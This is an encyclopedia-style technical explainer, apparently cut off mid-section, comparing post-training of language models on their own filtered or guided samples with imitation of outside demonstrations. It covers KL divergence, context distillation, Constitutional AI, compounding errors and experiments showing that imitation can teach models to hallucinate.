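# Training language models on their own samples instead of outside demonstrations

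## What training on a model's own samples means

Training on a model's own samples means shaping a language model's behaviour with answers it generated itself, where those answers have been guided, filtered or scored. The more familiar alternative is to collect good answers from people or a stronger model and train the model to imitate them. Developers use both, often on the same model. People who favour a model's own samples usually argue that this training changes the model less and does not teach it to state things it has no basis for. The obvious worry is that a model cannot demonstrate a skill it lacks.

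### Pretraining and post-training

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Software samples an answer from the model by drawing one token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. Because the draws are random, the same question can get different answers on different runs.

The probabilities come first from pretraining, which adjusts the model's parameters until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text, much of it from the web. A pretrained model continues text, which is often a poor way to answer a question. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model outputs George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of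 Florida, an executive order about faith-based organizations and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, gives Bush's name and his dates in office and stops.

That further training is called post-training, and it has two main methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token objective of pretraining but uses different text. Each example pairs a prompt with a target answer, and training raises the probability of that answer token by token. A target written by a person or another model is called a demonstration. Reinforcement learning (RL) has no target answer. The model samples several answers to a prompt, and a scorer rates them, such as a program that checks a sum or a second model trained to predict human preferences. The update then makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable.

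RL therefore always involves the model's own samples. SFT can use targets from the model or from another source, because the loss is the same either way. Much of the work on self-generated data is ordinary SFT on targets the model wrote.

### Who writes the answer

A developer who needs target answers can pay people to write them or copy them from a stronger model. Lambert thinks stronger models have largely replaced human writers for SFT, because they now write better answers at scale than most people do, with exceptions among the hardest reasoning problems. The other options use answers from the model being trained. One is to sample many answers and keep those that pass a filter, meaning a rule, classifier or checker. Another is to sample with a guide, meaning extra text such as an instruction, a principle or a worked answer, which the developer deletes before training. Many methods use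 both a filter and a guide.

The literature on these choices draws two distinctions that are easy to confuse. On-policy data are answers sampled from the model as it is at that moment in training, and all other data are off-policy. Off-model data are answers that a different model wrote. All off-model data are off-policy, but some off-policy data are not off-model. The LessWrong post *why does off model sft degrade capabilities* describes an example in which models answered chat questions under a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that told them to talk like a pirate. Each model was then trained on its own pirate answers, with the normal system prompt back in place. The models would hardly ever talk that way under the normal prompt, so the data are off-policy, but they are not off-model because the same parameters produced them. The comments on the post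 also describe pirate answers that a small Llama model wrote for training a Qwen model, which are both off-policy and off-model.

Data can also become off-policy as training changes the model. If a developer samples a dataset once and then trains on it for a thousand steps, only the first step uses answers sampled from the current model.

| Who writes the answer | On-policy? | Off-model? |
|---|---|---|
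| A person | No | No, since no model wrote it |
| A different model | No | Yes |
| The same model, under a guide that is absent in training | No | No |
| An earlier copy of the same model | No | No |
| The current model, given the plain prompt | Yes | No |

### Measuring how far apart two models are

Claims that one method "changes the model less" need a measure of change, and the usual one is KL divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same possible answers y,

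KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · ln( P(y) / Q(y) ).

The KL divergence KL(P‖Q) is the average, over answers drawn from P, of the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under P and its probability under Q. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping P and Q generally changes the value, so it is not a true distance, although people call it one.

Suppose a question has only two possible answers, a particular name and "I don't know". Half of the people who wrote demonstrations knew the name and gave it, so the target distribution P is 50% name and 50% "I don't know". The model's distribution Q is 1% name and 99% "I don't know". Then

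KL(P ‖ Q) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.99) ≈ 1.96 − 0.34 = 1.61

KL(Q ‖ P) = 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.5) + 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.5) ≈ −0.04 + 0.68 = 0.64.

The upper line, with the target first, is the forward KL. It is large here because the name makes up half of the target answers and the model almost never produces it. The lower line, with the model first, is the reverse KL. It weights each answer by how often the model gives it, so an answer the model rarely gives contributes little. If the model and the target swap distributions, so that the target is 99% "I don't know" and the model gives the name half the time, the two values swap as well. The reverse KL is then the large one, because the model often produces an answer that is rare in the target.

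Lambert shows that SFT minimises the forward KL, because its loss equals the forward KL plus a term that depends only on the training data. RL, in its common form with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, minimises the reverse KL to a target distribution. That target is found by multiplying each answer's probability under the starting model by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescaling the results to sum to one.

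Filtering a model's own samples can also move the training set some way from the model's usual behaviour. If a fixed filter keeps one sampled answer in ten, each kept answer is ten times as common in the training set as in the model's output, and the KL divergence from the kept answers to the model is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats.

The same formula also measures post-training shift, which is how far post-training moves a model's output distribution from where it started, including unintended changes. Here it compares the model's distributions before and after post-training, and there may be no target distribution. A report that a method has "lower KL" means little without knowing which two distributions were compared, in which order, and on which prompts.

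### The general recipe

Most methods for training on guided samples follow the same steps:

1. Choose prompts, from users, from a dataset or from the model itself.
2. Put a guide in front of each prompt and sample an answer.
3. Drop the answers that fail a filter.
4. Remove the guide, leaving plain pairs of prompt and answer.
5. Fine-tune on the pairs.
6. Perhaps repeat with the new model.

*Step-On-Feet Tuning* (2024) describes a single round in which a starting model p₀ receives a prompt x and a guide I, and samples a response y from p₀(y | x, I). Training then adjusts the parameters θ to minimise the average of −ln p_θ(y | x) over these samples. Because training leaves out the guide, the new model has to learn to respond without it as the starting model did with it.

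*Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes the fullest early version. It started from LLaMA-65b, a pretrained model that had not been trained as an assistant. The model wrote most of the prompts itself, working from 175 seed tasks and 20 kinds of question that a fixed model cannot answer or is likely to get wrong. It answered them with a guide in its prompt, which consisted of sixteen written principles and five worked examples and ran to more than 1,700 tokens. It was then trained on those answers without the guide. The resulting model, Dromedary, did better on alignment benchmarks than the original model did with the guide in its prompt.

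One of those worked examples shows how the recipe handles a factual question. A user asks who is president of the United States in 2025. The researchers wrote a short "internal thought", which notes that the question concerns 2025, that the model's knowledge ends in 2021, and that the rules on helpfulness, candour and dated knowledge apply. In the answer that follows, the assistant declines to predict, names Joe Biden as president at the cut-off and suggests a more recent source. When the model is given a new question of the same kind, such as who won an election in 2024, it receives the principles and examples as well, then samples its own thought and an answer. The researchers then delete the principles, the examples and the thought, leaving only the question and a candid reply. These steps don't guarantee that the reply is true. If the model named the wrong president for 2021, that error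 could enter the training set.

The best-documented method for handling harmful requests is in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, where the model receives guidance after its first attempt. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and a model trained only to be helpful recommends an app (the advice is made up, according to the paper). The model is then told to identify what is harmful in its reply, and it lists the invasion of privacy and the likely illegality. Next it is told to rewrite the reply, and the new version advises against the hacking and warns of legal trouble. The training pair contains only the original request and the rewrite, without the first reply, the critique or the two instructions. The critique and rewrite can be repeated several times, each time with a randomly chosen principle.

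An assistant already trained with RL on human judgments of helpfulness wrote those revisions, and a pretrained model was then fine-tuned on them. The data is therefore off-policy. Whether it is also off-model depends on whether a model and its own fine-tuned descendant count as different models. The literature has not settled this, and "own samples" often includes samples from a closely related model like this one.

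Side effects can appear even when every answer comes from the model. The first version of Dromedary tended to be too brief, and it sometimes recited a Wikipedia passage instead of answering. Sun and colleagues dealt with this by running the recipe again with a guide that asked for long, detailed replies. In the *Step-On-Feet Tuning* experiments with the optional last step, results improved over the first three to five rounds and then got worse.

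A filter accepts or rejects a whole answer, and most RL also gives each answer a single score. In on-policy distillation, the student model samples an answer and a teacher model scores every token of it. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares these methods to ways of learning chess. RL is like playing without a coach and learning only who won. Copying a stronger model is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. On-policy distillation is like having a coach grade each of the beginner's own moves. A token's score is its log probability under the teacher minus its log probability under the student, and the average score over the student's samples is the negative reverse KL.

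In one example from the post, a student model treats a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan only as arithmetic and doesn't account for the ice melting. The teacher penalizes the tokens where the reasoning goes wrong, but not the wrong final answer, because that answer is predictable from the reasoning before it. When the teacher is the same model as the student, or a copy of it, the method is called self-distillation. The teacher's prompt then often includes a guide, such as a correct solution, that the student's prompt lacks.

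### Where the idea came from

Self-alignment means training a model towards desired behaviour on answers it produced itself, usually with written principles or a filter. Early authors are usually said to have wanted to use fewer human labels, with limiting how far post-training shifts the model becoming a motive later. This account fits the 2023 papers well, but the earlier ones less well.

Removing a guide by training goes back at least to *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), also from Anthropic. They found that large models behaved better when given a prompt of fourteen invented conversations, about 4,600 words long, in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. But the prompt took up part of the limited text a model can process at once, and it used extra computation and memory every time. So they introduced context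 distillation, which trains a model to make the same predictions without the prompt as it originally made with it. The loss is KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X)), where C is the prompt and X is the text. This was not yet training on the model's own samples, because X came from a large corpus such as the pretraining data and the model supplied only the target probabilities.

Askell and colleagues used the technique to save context space and computation, and to avoid overfitting. They do not list saving labels as a reason. A model given the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on that list instead learns to predict similar lists, with no particular reason to begin at 64. They also worried that fine-tuning on so little text would limit the model's capabilities, and they tested the distilled models for such losses. Limiting unintended change was therefore already a goal in 2021.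 The distilled model did slightly worse than the prompted one, which people preferred about 53% of the time when they compared the two.

Bai and colleagues list four motives for Constitutional AI. They wanted to study how AI systems could help supervise other AI systems, stop their assistant from being evasive, make the principles behind its behaviour open to inspection, and change those principles without collecting new human feedback each time. Human labels were a concern partly because they had taught an earlier assistant to be evasive, when crowdworkers in Anthropic's previous work rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. Bai and colleagues still used human labels for helpfulness. The main purpose of the fine-tuning stage was to change the distribution of the model's answers so that RL would need less exploration.

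The standard account fits the work of Sun and colleagues well. They used fewer than 300 lines of human writing, which they compare with 77,000 annotations for OpenAI's InstructGPT and 52,000 for Alpaca, a model trained on the outputs of another OpenAI model. They also criticize the quality and biases of human annotation, and they object to copying from models such as ChatGPT because the copy still depends indirectly on all the human supervision that went into the original. They do not argue that copying harms the model being trained.

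Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, also give cost as the reason, since good annotation is hard to scale. Despite the title, their method trains a model on answers written by people, not on its own. They took 502,000 passages of human-written web text and had a model write an instruction that each passage could answer. A model then rated the pairs on a five-point scale, and the strictest cut kept about 42,000. Training counted only the tokens of the answer, so every word that the final model learned to produce came from a person. The model contributed the instructions and the filtering. Without the filtering, adding pairs did not improve instruction following, however many they used.

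Cost is still a motive. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference judgment costs about a dollar or more, and one from a model costs less than a cent. In *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2025) have the model write the prompts, write two answers to each and pick the better one. They present this mainly as a way to avoid expensive data, but they also report that it left the model's average on a set of general benchmarks almost unchanged. Gemma-2-9B-it averaged 74.28 before training and 74.41 after it. Training with the same algorithm on UltraFeedback, an outside dataset, lowered the average to 70.38. The prompts, the answers and the judge all differ between the two runs, so the comparison doesn't show which of them caused the drop.

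By the time of the Thinking Machines post, preserving a model's earlier behaviour had become a reason in itself to train on the model's own samples. The company wanted to teach Qwen3-8B the contents of its internal documents without losing the model's ability to follow instructions. The usual approach is to mix in pretraining data, but the company had no access to Qwen's. Instead, it had the original Qwen3-8B answer prompts from a public chat dataset and added those answers to the documents. Training on these answers penalises the forward KL from the original model to the new one. Answers from the larger Qwen3-32B preserved instruction-following less well.

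## Theoretical arguments for and against copying an outside source

Three arguments count against training a model on answers from an outside source. The source knows different things from the model, small copying errors can grow over a long answer, and the model's own filtered answers are closer to its existing behaviour than any other acceptable answers. However, a model learns nothing on average from its own samples unless a guide or a filter changes what goes into the training set.

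### Demonstrators who know more or less than the model

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the best-known version of the knowledge argument in a 2023 talk at Berkeley. According to the AI news site The Decoder, he compared a pretrained model to a graph of facts, and fine-tuning to learning a function that reads answers off the graph. If the fine-tuning data include a question about the genre of Star Wars, and the answer was in the pretraining data, the model only learns to report information it already has. But suppose another question asks for the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the pretraining data didn't contain the answer, "Solo". Training on the correct answer then teaches the model to make up answers when it lacks the information.

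Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 factual questions. A demonstrator answers 90, including the model's 60, and writes "I don't know" for the other ten. SFT on these demonstrations trains the model to report 60 facts and to produce 30 answers it has no basis for. The ten admissions don't help much, because they mark the limits of the demonstrator's knowledge, not the model's. If the model can't tell which 30 of its 40 unknown questions the demonstrator answered, it gets the lowest loss by answering three-quarters of the time when it doesn't know. On 100 new, similar questions, it would give 60 correct answers, 30 guesses and ten admissions. If one guess in ten is right, 27 of its answers would be false.

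A demonstrator who knows less than the model causes the opposite error. If the model can answer 60 of the questions and the demonstrator can answer only 40 of those 60, SFT trains the model to deny knowing 20 facts that it knows. Both errors occur if the demonstrator and the model each know 60 facts but have only 40 in common. SFT then trains the model to guess on 20 questions and to deny knowing the answers to 20 others that it could have answered.

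The guessing follows from what imitation asks for. Let x be the prompt, y the answer, and h something the demonstrator knows and the model does not. The best imitation available to the model is

P(y | x) = Σ P(h | x) · P(y | x, h), summed over the possible values of h.

Sampling from this is the same as picking a value of h at random, weighted by the probability the model assigns it, and then talking like someone who knows it is true. The lecture slides for Stanford's *Imitation Learning* give an example from scraped conversations in which one person asks another about last weekend's basketball game. A model that copies this has no information about whether there was a game. The slides suggest giving the model the missing context, or collecting demonstrations from people who see only the model's input. Neither is practical for general knowledge, since nobody can write down everything an annotator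 knows.

Goldberg (2023) gives the fullest written account of Schulman's argument in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, and limits it to questions that the model must answer from its own knowledge. This excludes summarising a supplied text and writing fiction. The argument does apply to copying another model. A public model trained on GPT's answers would learn to make up facts that GPT knew but it didn't, and might learn to abstain on facts that GPT lacked. Schulman also predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's output would hallucinate more.

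Goldberg's claim that the argument "provably holds" is too strong, because the argument depends on how the model generalises. Training on a fact the model doesn't know might make it memorise that one pair, which Goldberg considers harmless, or might teach it to make up facts in general. A commenter on the post suggested that fine-tuning all of a model's parameters may simply add the fact to its knowledge, as pretraining does. Another pointed out that in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper the SFT models hallucinated less than the RL models. A third replied that the figure pools several model sizes and that SFT has this advantage only in the largest. We can't tell from theory which of these effects dominates.

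### What a model needs in order to learn to abstain

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, offer a more exact account. When a model can't work out the individual answers to unfamiliar questions, it can still lower its loss by finding the single distribution of responses that does best across all of them:

P_unf = argmin over P of Σ L(P, sᵢ), summed over the unfamiliar examples,

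where sᵢ is the target or reward attached to example i and L is the loss. They call this an intelligent "blind guess", and they propose that the model falls back on it whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

Under SFT, the blind guess is the mix of targets attached to the unfamiliar examples. In the case above, that mix is three-quarters names and one-quarter "I don't know". If every question the model can't answer had the target "I don't know", the blind guess would be to abstain. The "I don't know" labels therefore have to go on the questions that the model itself can't answer. In a test by Kang and colleagues, placing the same number of labels without regard to what the model knew did not teach it when to abstain.

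Under RL, a model that doesn't know the answer learns to give whatever response earns the most reward on average. Kang and colleagues compare two reward schemes that both give +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. With four options and no knowledge, a guess earns 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average. If abstaining also earns −3, guessing is better. If abstaining earns 0, the model does better to abstain unless its chance of being right is above 60%. RL that penalizes abstaining as much as a wrong answer therefore trains a model to guess, just as demonstrations can.

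The model also needs some internal sign of whether it knows an answer, which Schulman thought models had, at least for simple questions. And it has to decline to answer sometimes before a scorer can reward it for doing so. Goldberg points out that a model may never say "I don't know" unprompted, and suggests some supervised training on such answers first, although the model may then overuse them. Schulman likewise thought that demonstrations could teach a model how to express uncertainty and that RL could teach it when to do so.

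The problem can arise no matter who wrote the answer. Suppose a model samples ten guesses at a name it doesn't know, and a filter keeps the one that happens to be right. The resulting training pair is the same one the better-informed demonstrator would have written. A developer could instead quiz the model and write "I don't know" by hand as the target for each question it can't answer. That data would be off-policy, but it would avoid the problem. The argument therefore supports matching the targets to the model's knowledge. Sampling from the model is useful for finding out what it knows, but using the samples as targets doesn't guarantee the match.

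### Errors that compound over a long answer

During SFT on a demonstration, the model predicts each token from the demonstrator's earlier tokens. When it answers a user, it has to continue from the tokens it has generated itself. *Bridging the Training-Inference Gap in LLMs by Leveraging Self-Generated Tokens* (Cen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes how a small mistake can lead to text unlike anything in the training data, where the model is more likely to make another mistake. This is usually called exposure bias.

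The theory comes from work on robots and other systems that learn by copying an expert's actions, a method called behaviour cloning. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start from an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell. Let T be the number of steps, with each step costing between 0 and 1, and let ε be the learner's error rate in the situations the expert gets into. Then

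expected cost of the learner ≤ expected cost of the expert + T²ε.

The bound grows with the square of T because the learner has about an ε chance of making its first mistake at each step, and in the worst case it gets every later step wrong too. Adding up the remaining steps gives about εT²/2 mistakes. With an error rate of 0.1%, the bound of εT² is 10 extra mistakes in 100 steps and 40 in 200.

If ε is instead the error rate in the situations the learner itself gets into, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong step can add to the later cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1, the same error rate gives at most 0.1 extra mistakes in 100 steps and 0.2 in 200. If the expert can't repair a mistake, u can be as large as T, and the improvement disappears. In a written answer, a teacher can often correct a wrong digit on the next line, but it can't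 correct a wrong one-word verdict if the format allows no revision.

Ross and colleagues designed an algorithm called DAgger to obtain the better bound. It first trains a learner on the expert's runs. It then lets the learner act, asks the expert what to do in each situation the learner reached, adds those answers to the dataset and retrains on everything, repeating this for many rounds. On-policy distillation works in much the same way, with the teacher model as the expert. *Rethinking Knowledge Distillation for Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which studies models that fill in masked text over several steps, still uses the contrast between T²ε and Tε to justify on-policy distillation. The paper also gives an extreme two-step example in which the student matches its target perfectly in every state it meets in training, but almost everything it generates is wrong.

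This argument supports on-policy teaching but gives little support to self-training without a teacher. Training on its own samples exposes a model to the situations it gets into, but provides no guidance on what to do there. A filter can discard a bad answer without showing where it went wrong or how to recover.

Cen and colleagues' method falls between training on a model's own samples and copying an outside source. In their example, Joe bids $160,000 for a painting and Nelly pays $2,000 more than three times that. The model answers $484,000 instead of $482,000. It then predicts each token of its solution again, this time with a reference answer in the prompt, and replaces the second 4 with a 2. Training uses the corrected token. The method needs no separate teacher, but somebody has to supply the reference answer.

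### When the compounding argument fails, and when it returns

The quadratic bound may not apply to SFT at all. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, note that the classic analysis counts wrong actions, whereas language models train on the logarithmic loss. The log loss of an answer is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so minimising it fits the distribution of whole answers. Suppose a learner has n demonstrations, Π is the set of models it could become, and the total reward for an answer lies between 0 and R. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the shortfall is then of order

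R · log|Π| / n,

which does not depend on length. If the total reward can grow with the number of steps, so that R = T, the shortfall grows linearly. Foster and colleagues also prove that correction by the expert during training can't improve on this without further assumptions.

The result requires that Π contain the expert and that the learner use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. If the expert chooses partly at random, as a sampled language model does, quadratic growth can be unavoidable when rewards add up over the answer. A condition similar to the recoverability of mistakes makes the growth linear again. In small language experiments, Foster and colleagues found that length made little difference, with some complications.

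A small student often can't represent a strong teacher, and then the length of the answer matters again. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) constructs cases where the best model available to the student is at a squared Hellinger distance of ε² from the teacher, but next-token training produces a model at a squared distance of order ε²T, where T is the number of tokens in the answer. (Hellinger distance is another way to compare two distributions.) If ε² is 0.001 and the answer has 1,000 tokens, a student that could have been very close to the teacher may end up very far away.

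More data from the teacher would not fix this, and on-policy correction might not either. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, every objective that sums losses over tokens has this problem, including those used for online imitation. A different kind of estimator avoids it in principle but takes too much computation to be practical. The compounding argument is therefore strongest when a weak model copies a much stronger one, but that is also the case where on-policy correction is least guaranteed to help.

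The remedy also depends on the teacher being able to continue from whatever the student wrote. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, report that as the student's text gets longer, the teacher's predictions become less confident and distinguish less well between good and bad next tokens. The corrections therefore weaken late in a long answer, where, according to this theory, the student has drifted furthest.

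In *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, Di, Li and colleagues (2026) examine another weakness by treating the starting model as a second teacher alongside the outside one. SFT on the teachers' answers (forward KL) trains the student toward an average of the teachers' probabilities, while on-policy distillation (reverse KL) trains it toward their geometric mean, rescaled to sum to one.

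Suppose a question has two possible answers. An outside expert gives the right one a probability of 0.999, and the starting model gives it 0.5. With equal weights, the average is 0.75 and the rescaled geometric mean is 0.97, so reverse KL, which produces the geometric mean, keeps more of the expert's knowledge. But if the starting model gives the right answer only 0.00001, the average is 0.50 and the geometric mean is 0.09, so reverse KL loses most of the expert's correction.

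Some theory still favours on-policy feedback. Di and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Sriraman and colleagues about experts whose demonstrations contain noise. The number of samples needed to match the clean expert from demonstrations alone can grow exponentially with length. It grows only polynomially for an on-policy method that uses knowledge of how the noise works.

### The closest acceptable answers

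In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) make the most direct argument for self-generated targets. They wanted to make reasoning models refuse harmful requests without damaging their other abilities.

For a given prompt, let p be the starting model's distribution over answers, and α the probability that a fixed filter accepts an answer drawn from p. Let p⁺ be the distribution of the accepted answers, so that p⁺(y) = p(y)/α. Now take any training target r made up only of accepted answers. On those answers p(y) = α · p⁺(y), and therefore

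ln( r(y) / p(y) ) = ln( r(y) / p⁺(y) ) − ln α.

Averaging both sides over answers drawn from r gives

KL(r ‖ p) = −ln α + KL(r ‖ p⁺).

The first term is the same for every target. The second is zero when r equals p⁺ and positive otherwise. So the model's own filtered distribution is closer to the model than any other distribution over accepted answers.

Suppose a model gives an unsafe answer with probability 0.5 and three safe answers, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. A filter that rejects the unsafe answer accepts half of the samples, and the KL divergence from the filtered target to the model is ln 2, or 0.693. An outside teacher might instead give A, B and C probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The KL divergence from the teacher's target to the model is 1.795, which is 1.102 more than is necessary to exclude the unsafe answer.

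| Target | Unsafe | A | B | C | KL(target ‖ model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own samples | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Own samples, filtered | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.693 |
| Guided samples, filtered | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.934 |
| Teacher's answers | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.795 |

The ranking only makes sense if the divergence is measured from the target to the model. In the other direction, it is infinite for all three safe targets, because the model sometimes gives an unsafe answer that has zero probability under those targets.

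Plain filtering requires many samples when a model rarely refuses. If the filter accepts one sample in a thousand, a developer needs about a thousand samples for each training example. Lee and colleagues therefore add an instruction, called a guide, when sampling on harmful prompts. The guide states that the request is harmful and that the model should refuse. They sample without it on benign prompts.

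A guide can raise the acceptance rate without moving the target further from the model only if it multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor. The guide in the table raises the acceptance rate from 0.5 to 0.9 by giving A, B and C a probability of 0.3 each, which multiplies their probabilities by 1, 2 and 6. As a result, the target after filtering is 0.241 further from the model than it needs to be. Lee and colleagues prove that this excess is at most ln(1 + V), where V is the variance of those factors divided by the square of their mean, both taken over the model's own accepted answers. Here the bound is 0.511.

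Their main theorem compares the whole method with copying a teacher. Let λ be the share of harmful prompts. Let G_b and G_h be the teacher's average excess on benign and harmful prompts, and H the guide's average excess on harmful ones. Then

teacher's average KL − ThinkSafe's average KL = (1 − λ)G_b + λG_h − λH.

With the figures in the table, if half of the prompts are harmful and the teacher's excess on benign prompts is 0.2, ThinkSafe's targets are closer by about 0.53. But the teacher's targets can be closer if it already answers much as the student does. With an excess of 0.05 on benign prompts and 0.1 on harmful ones, they would be closer by about 0.05. The formula doesn't include the teacher's size.

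The arguments so far describe the training targets, which a model never fits exactly. If δ is the KL divergence from the target to the trained model, the chance of an answer that the filter would reject is at most 1 − e^(−δ), or about 9.5% when δ is 0.1. The same bound holds for a teacher's filtered answers. Self-generation also limits how much benign answers change. If the filter accepts a fraction α of benign samples, the average of any quality score between 0 and 1 on a benign prompt changes by at most 1 − α + √(δ/2). With α = 0.98 and δ = 0.02, that is 0.12, which would still allow a sizeable loss of accuracy. The limit also doesn't cover kinds of prompt missing from the training set, although training changes parameters that the model uses for those too.

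### Why unfiltered samples teach nothing on average

Suppose a developer samples answers from a model and trains the model on all of them, with no guide and no filter. SFT follows the gradient of the log probability of each answer. Before the first update, the average of that gradient over the model's own samples is

Σ p_θ(y) · ∇ ln p_θ(y) = Σ ∇p_θ(y)

= ∇ Σ p_θ(y) = ∇ 1 = 0.

The first line uses ∇ ln p = ∇p / p. The second line holds because the probabilities always sum to one. The gradient from each sampled answer raises that answer's probability, but on average these gradients cancel.

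With a filter, the same calculation gives ∇ ln α. Training on filtered samples therefore starts by making the model more likely to pass the filter, and its initial direction is the same as that of RL with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. In the example with four answers, if each answer has its own adjustable score, the average push on each score is the answer's target probability minus its current probability. Filtering pushes the unsafe answer down by 0.5 and the safe ones up by 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The teacher's data also push the unsafe answer down by 0.5, but they push A down by 0.2 and C up by 0.65.

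Whatever a model learns on average from its own samples comes from the guidance used to generate them or the filter used to select them. For Dromedary, that was mainly the written principles and worked examples. Self-distillation has the same limit, because every token scores zero if the teacher and student are identical and see the same prompt.

The cancellation is exact only on average, at the start of training and under plain sampling. Training repeatedly on a small set of samples makes those particular answers more likely. Software also often samples with a setting that favours probable answers. If a model gives two answers 60% and 40% of the time, a common setting that squares the probabilities and rescales them produces 69% and 31%, and training on that output shifts the model towards the more common answer. Cen and colleagues always use the model's most likely choice as the corrected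 token. They leave out every position where it matches the original token, because they expect training on those positions to teach only trivial solutions.

Unfiltered samples can still be useful alongside other training. After new data have changed a model's behavior, training on samples from the original version shifts it back. Thinking Machines used samples this way to preserve instruction-following.

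### What closeness does not guarantee

Lee and colleagues say that the KL divergence of the target does not determine how well the trained model performs. Suppose A in the table is a curt refusal, B a polite one, and C a refusal that explains the danger and suggests somewhere to get help. The filter accepts all three. If a careful reader scored them 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, the model's own filtered answers would average 0.51 and the teacher's 0.79. The model's own filtered answers are the closest target but the worst of the three safe ones in the table, because the model rarely gives C and the filter does not favor C over A or B.

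A scorer that graded the answers could do better with the model's own samples. But with these scores, any distribution over the safe answers that averages 0.79 has a KL divergence from the model of at least 1.79, almost exactly the teacher's figure. The better answers therefore require the teacher's extra distance from the model. In other cases, the extra distance might come from differences in wording or format, and copying them would change the model without improving its answers. The KL divergence alone doesn't show which kind of difference is responsible.

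The model may also produce few or no good samples to select. If it puts a false claim in every refusal and the filter checks only for safety, the claim goes into every training example. If it gives a correct answer once in a million samples, even a perfect filter would need about a million samples to find one, while a demonstrator could write it down. Lee and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for ThinkSafe, which assumes that earlier training has taught the model to recognise harm and that the filter identifies it accurately.

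## Experiments on whether imitation causes false statements

In several experiments, models that memorised many new facts during fine-tuning began to make errors on some facts they had previously got right. These experiments are weaker evidence for the broader claim that copying a stronger model causes false statements. Most of them added new facts to the training data without using a stronger model's answers, and most counted errors on facts the model used to get right rather than inventions about things it had never learned.

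### Imitating ChatGPT

The best-known studies date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are now several generations old. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on ChatGPT's answers, mostly from conversations users shared online. The training sets ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. About 70 crowdworkers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated around 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

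Imitation lowered scores, however, on Natural Questions, which tests knowledge of Wikipedia topics. The 7B model fell from 17% to 10% and the 13B model from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%. Imitation also didn't improve scores on exam questions, coding or school mathematics. Starting from a larger model helped, but adding more imitation data did not.

The models had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the model trained on 150 million tokens and 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, a user asks how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another. The imitation model gives an overview, a numbered list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT does, but the content is wrong, which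 a rater without expertise could easily miss.

This is good evidence that imitation can copy the manner of a well-informed answer without the information, but not that imitation lowers accuracy everywhere. When Gudibande and colleagues trained models on about 6,000 ChatGPT-written examples resembling Natural Questions, accuracy rose to 22% for the 7B model and 27% for the 13B model. ChatGPT was also the teacher in broad imitation, so copying a better-informed model can't alone explain the drop there. They suspected that the drop came from a mismatch between conversational training data and the format of the benchmarks. They only conjectured that the models had learned to guess, and Natural Questions scores could not have shown this, because a made-up name and an admission of ignorance both score zero.

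### Adding facts the model does not know

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied new facts in isolation. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a Google model, on 6,142 short question-and-answer pairs built from the database Wikidata, covering facts such as where a place is or whom someone married.

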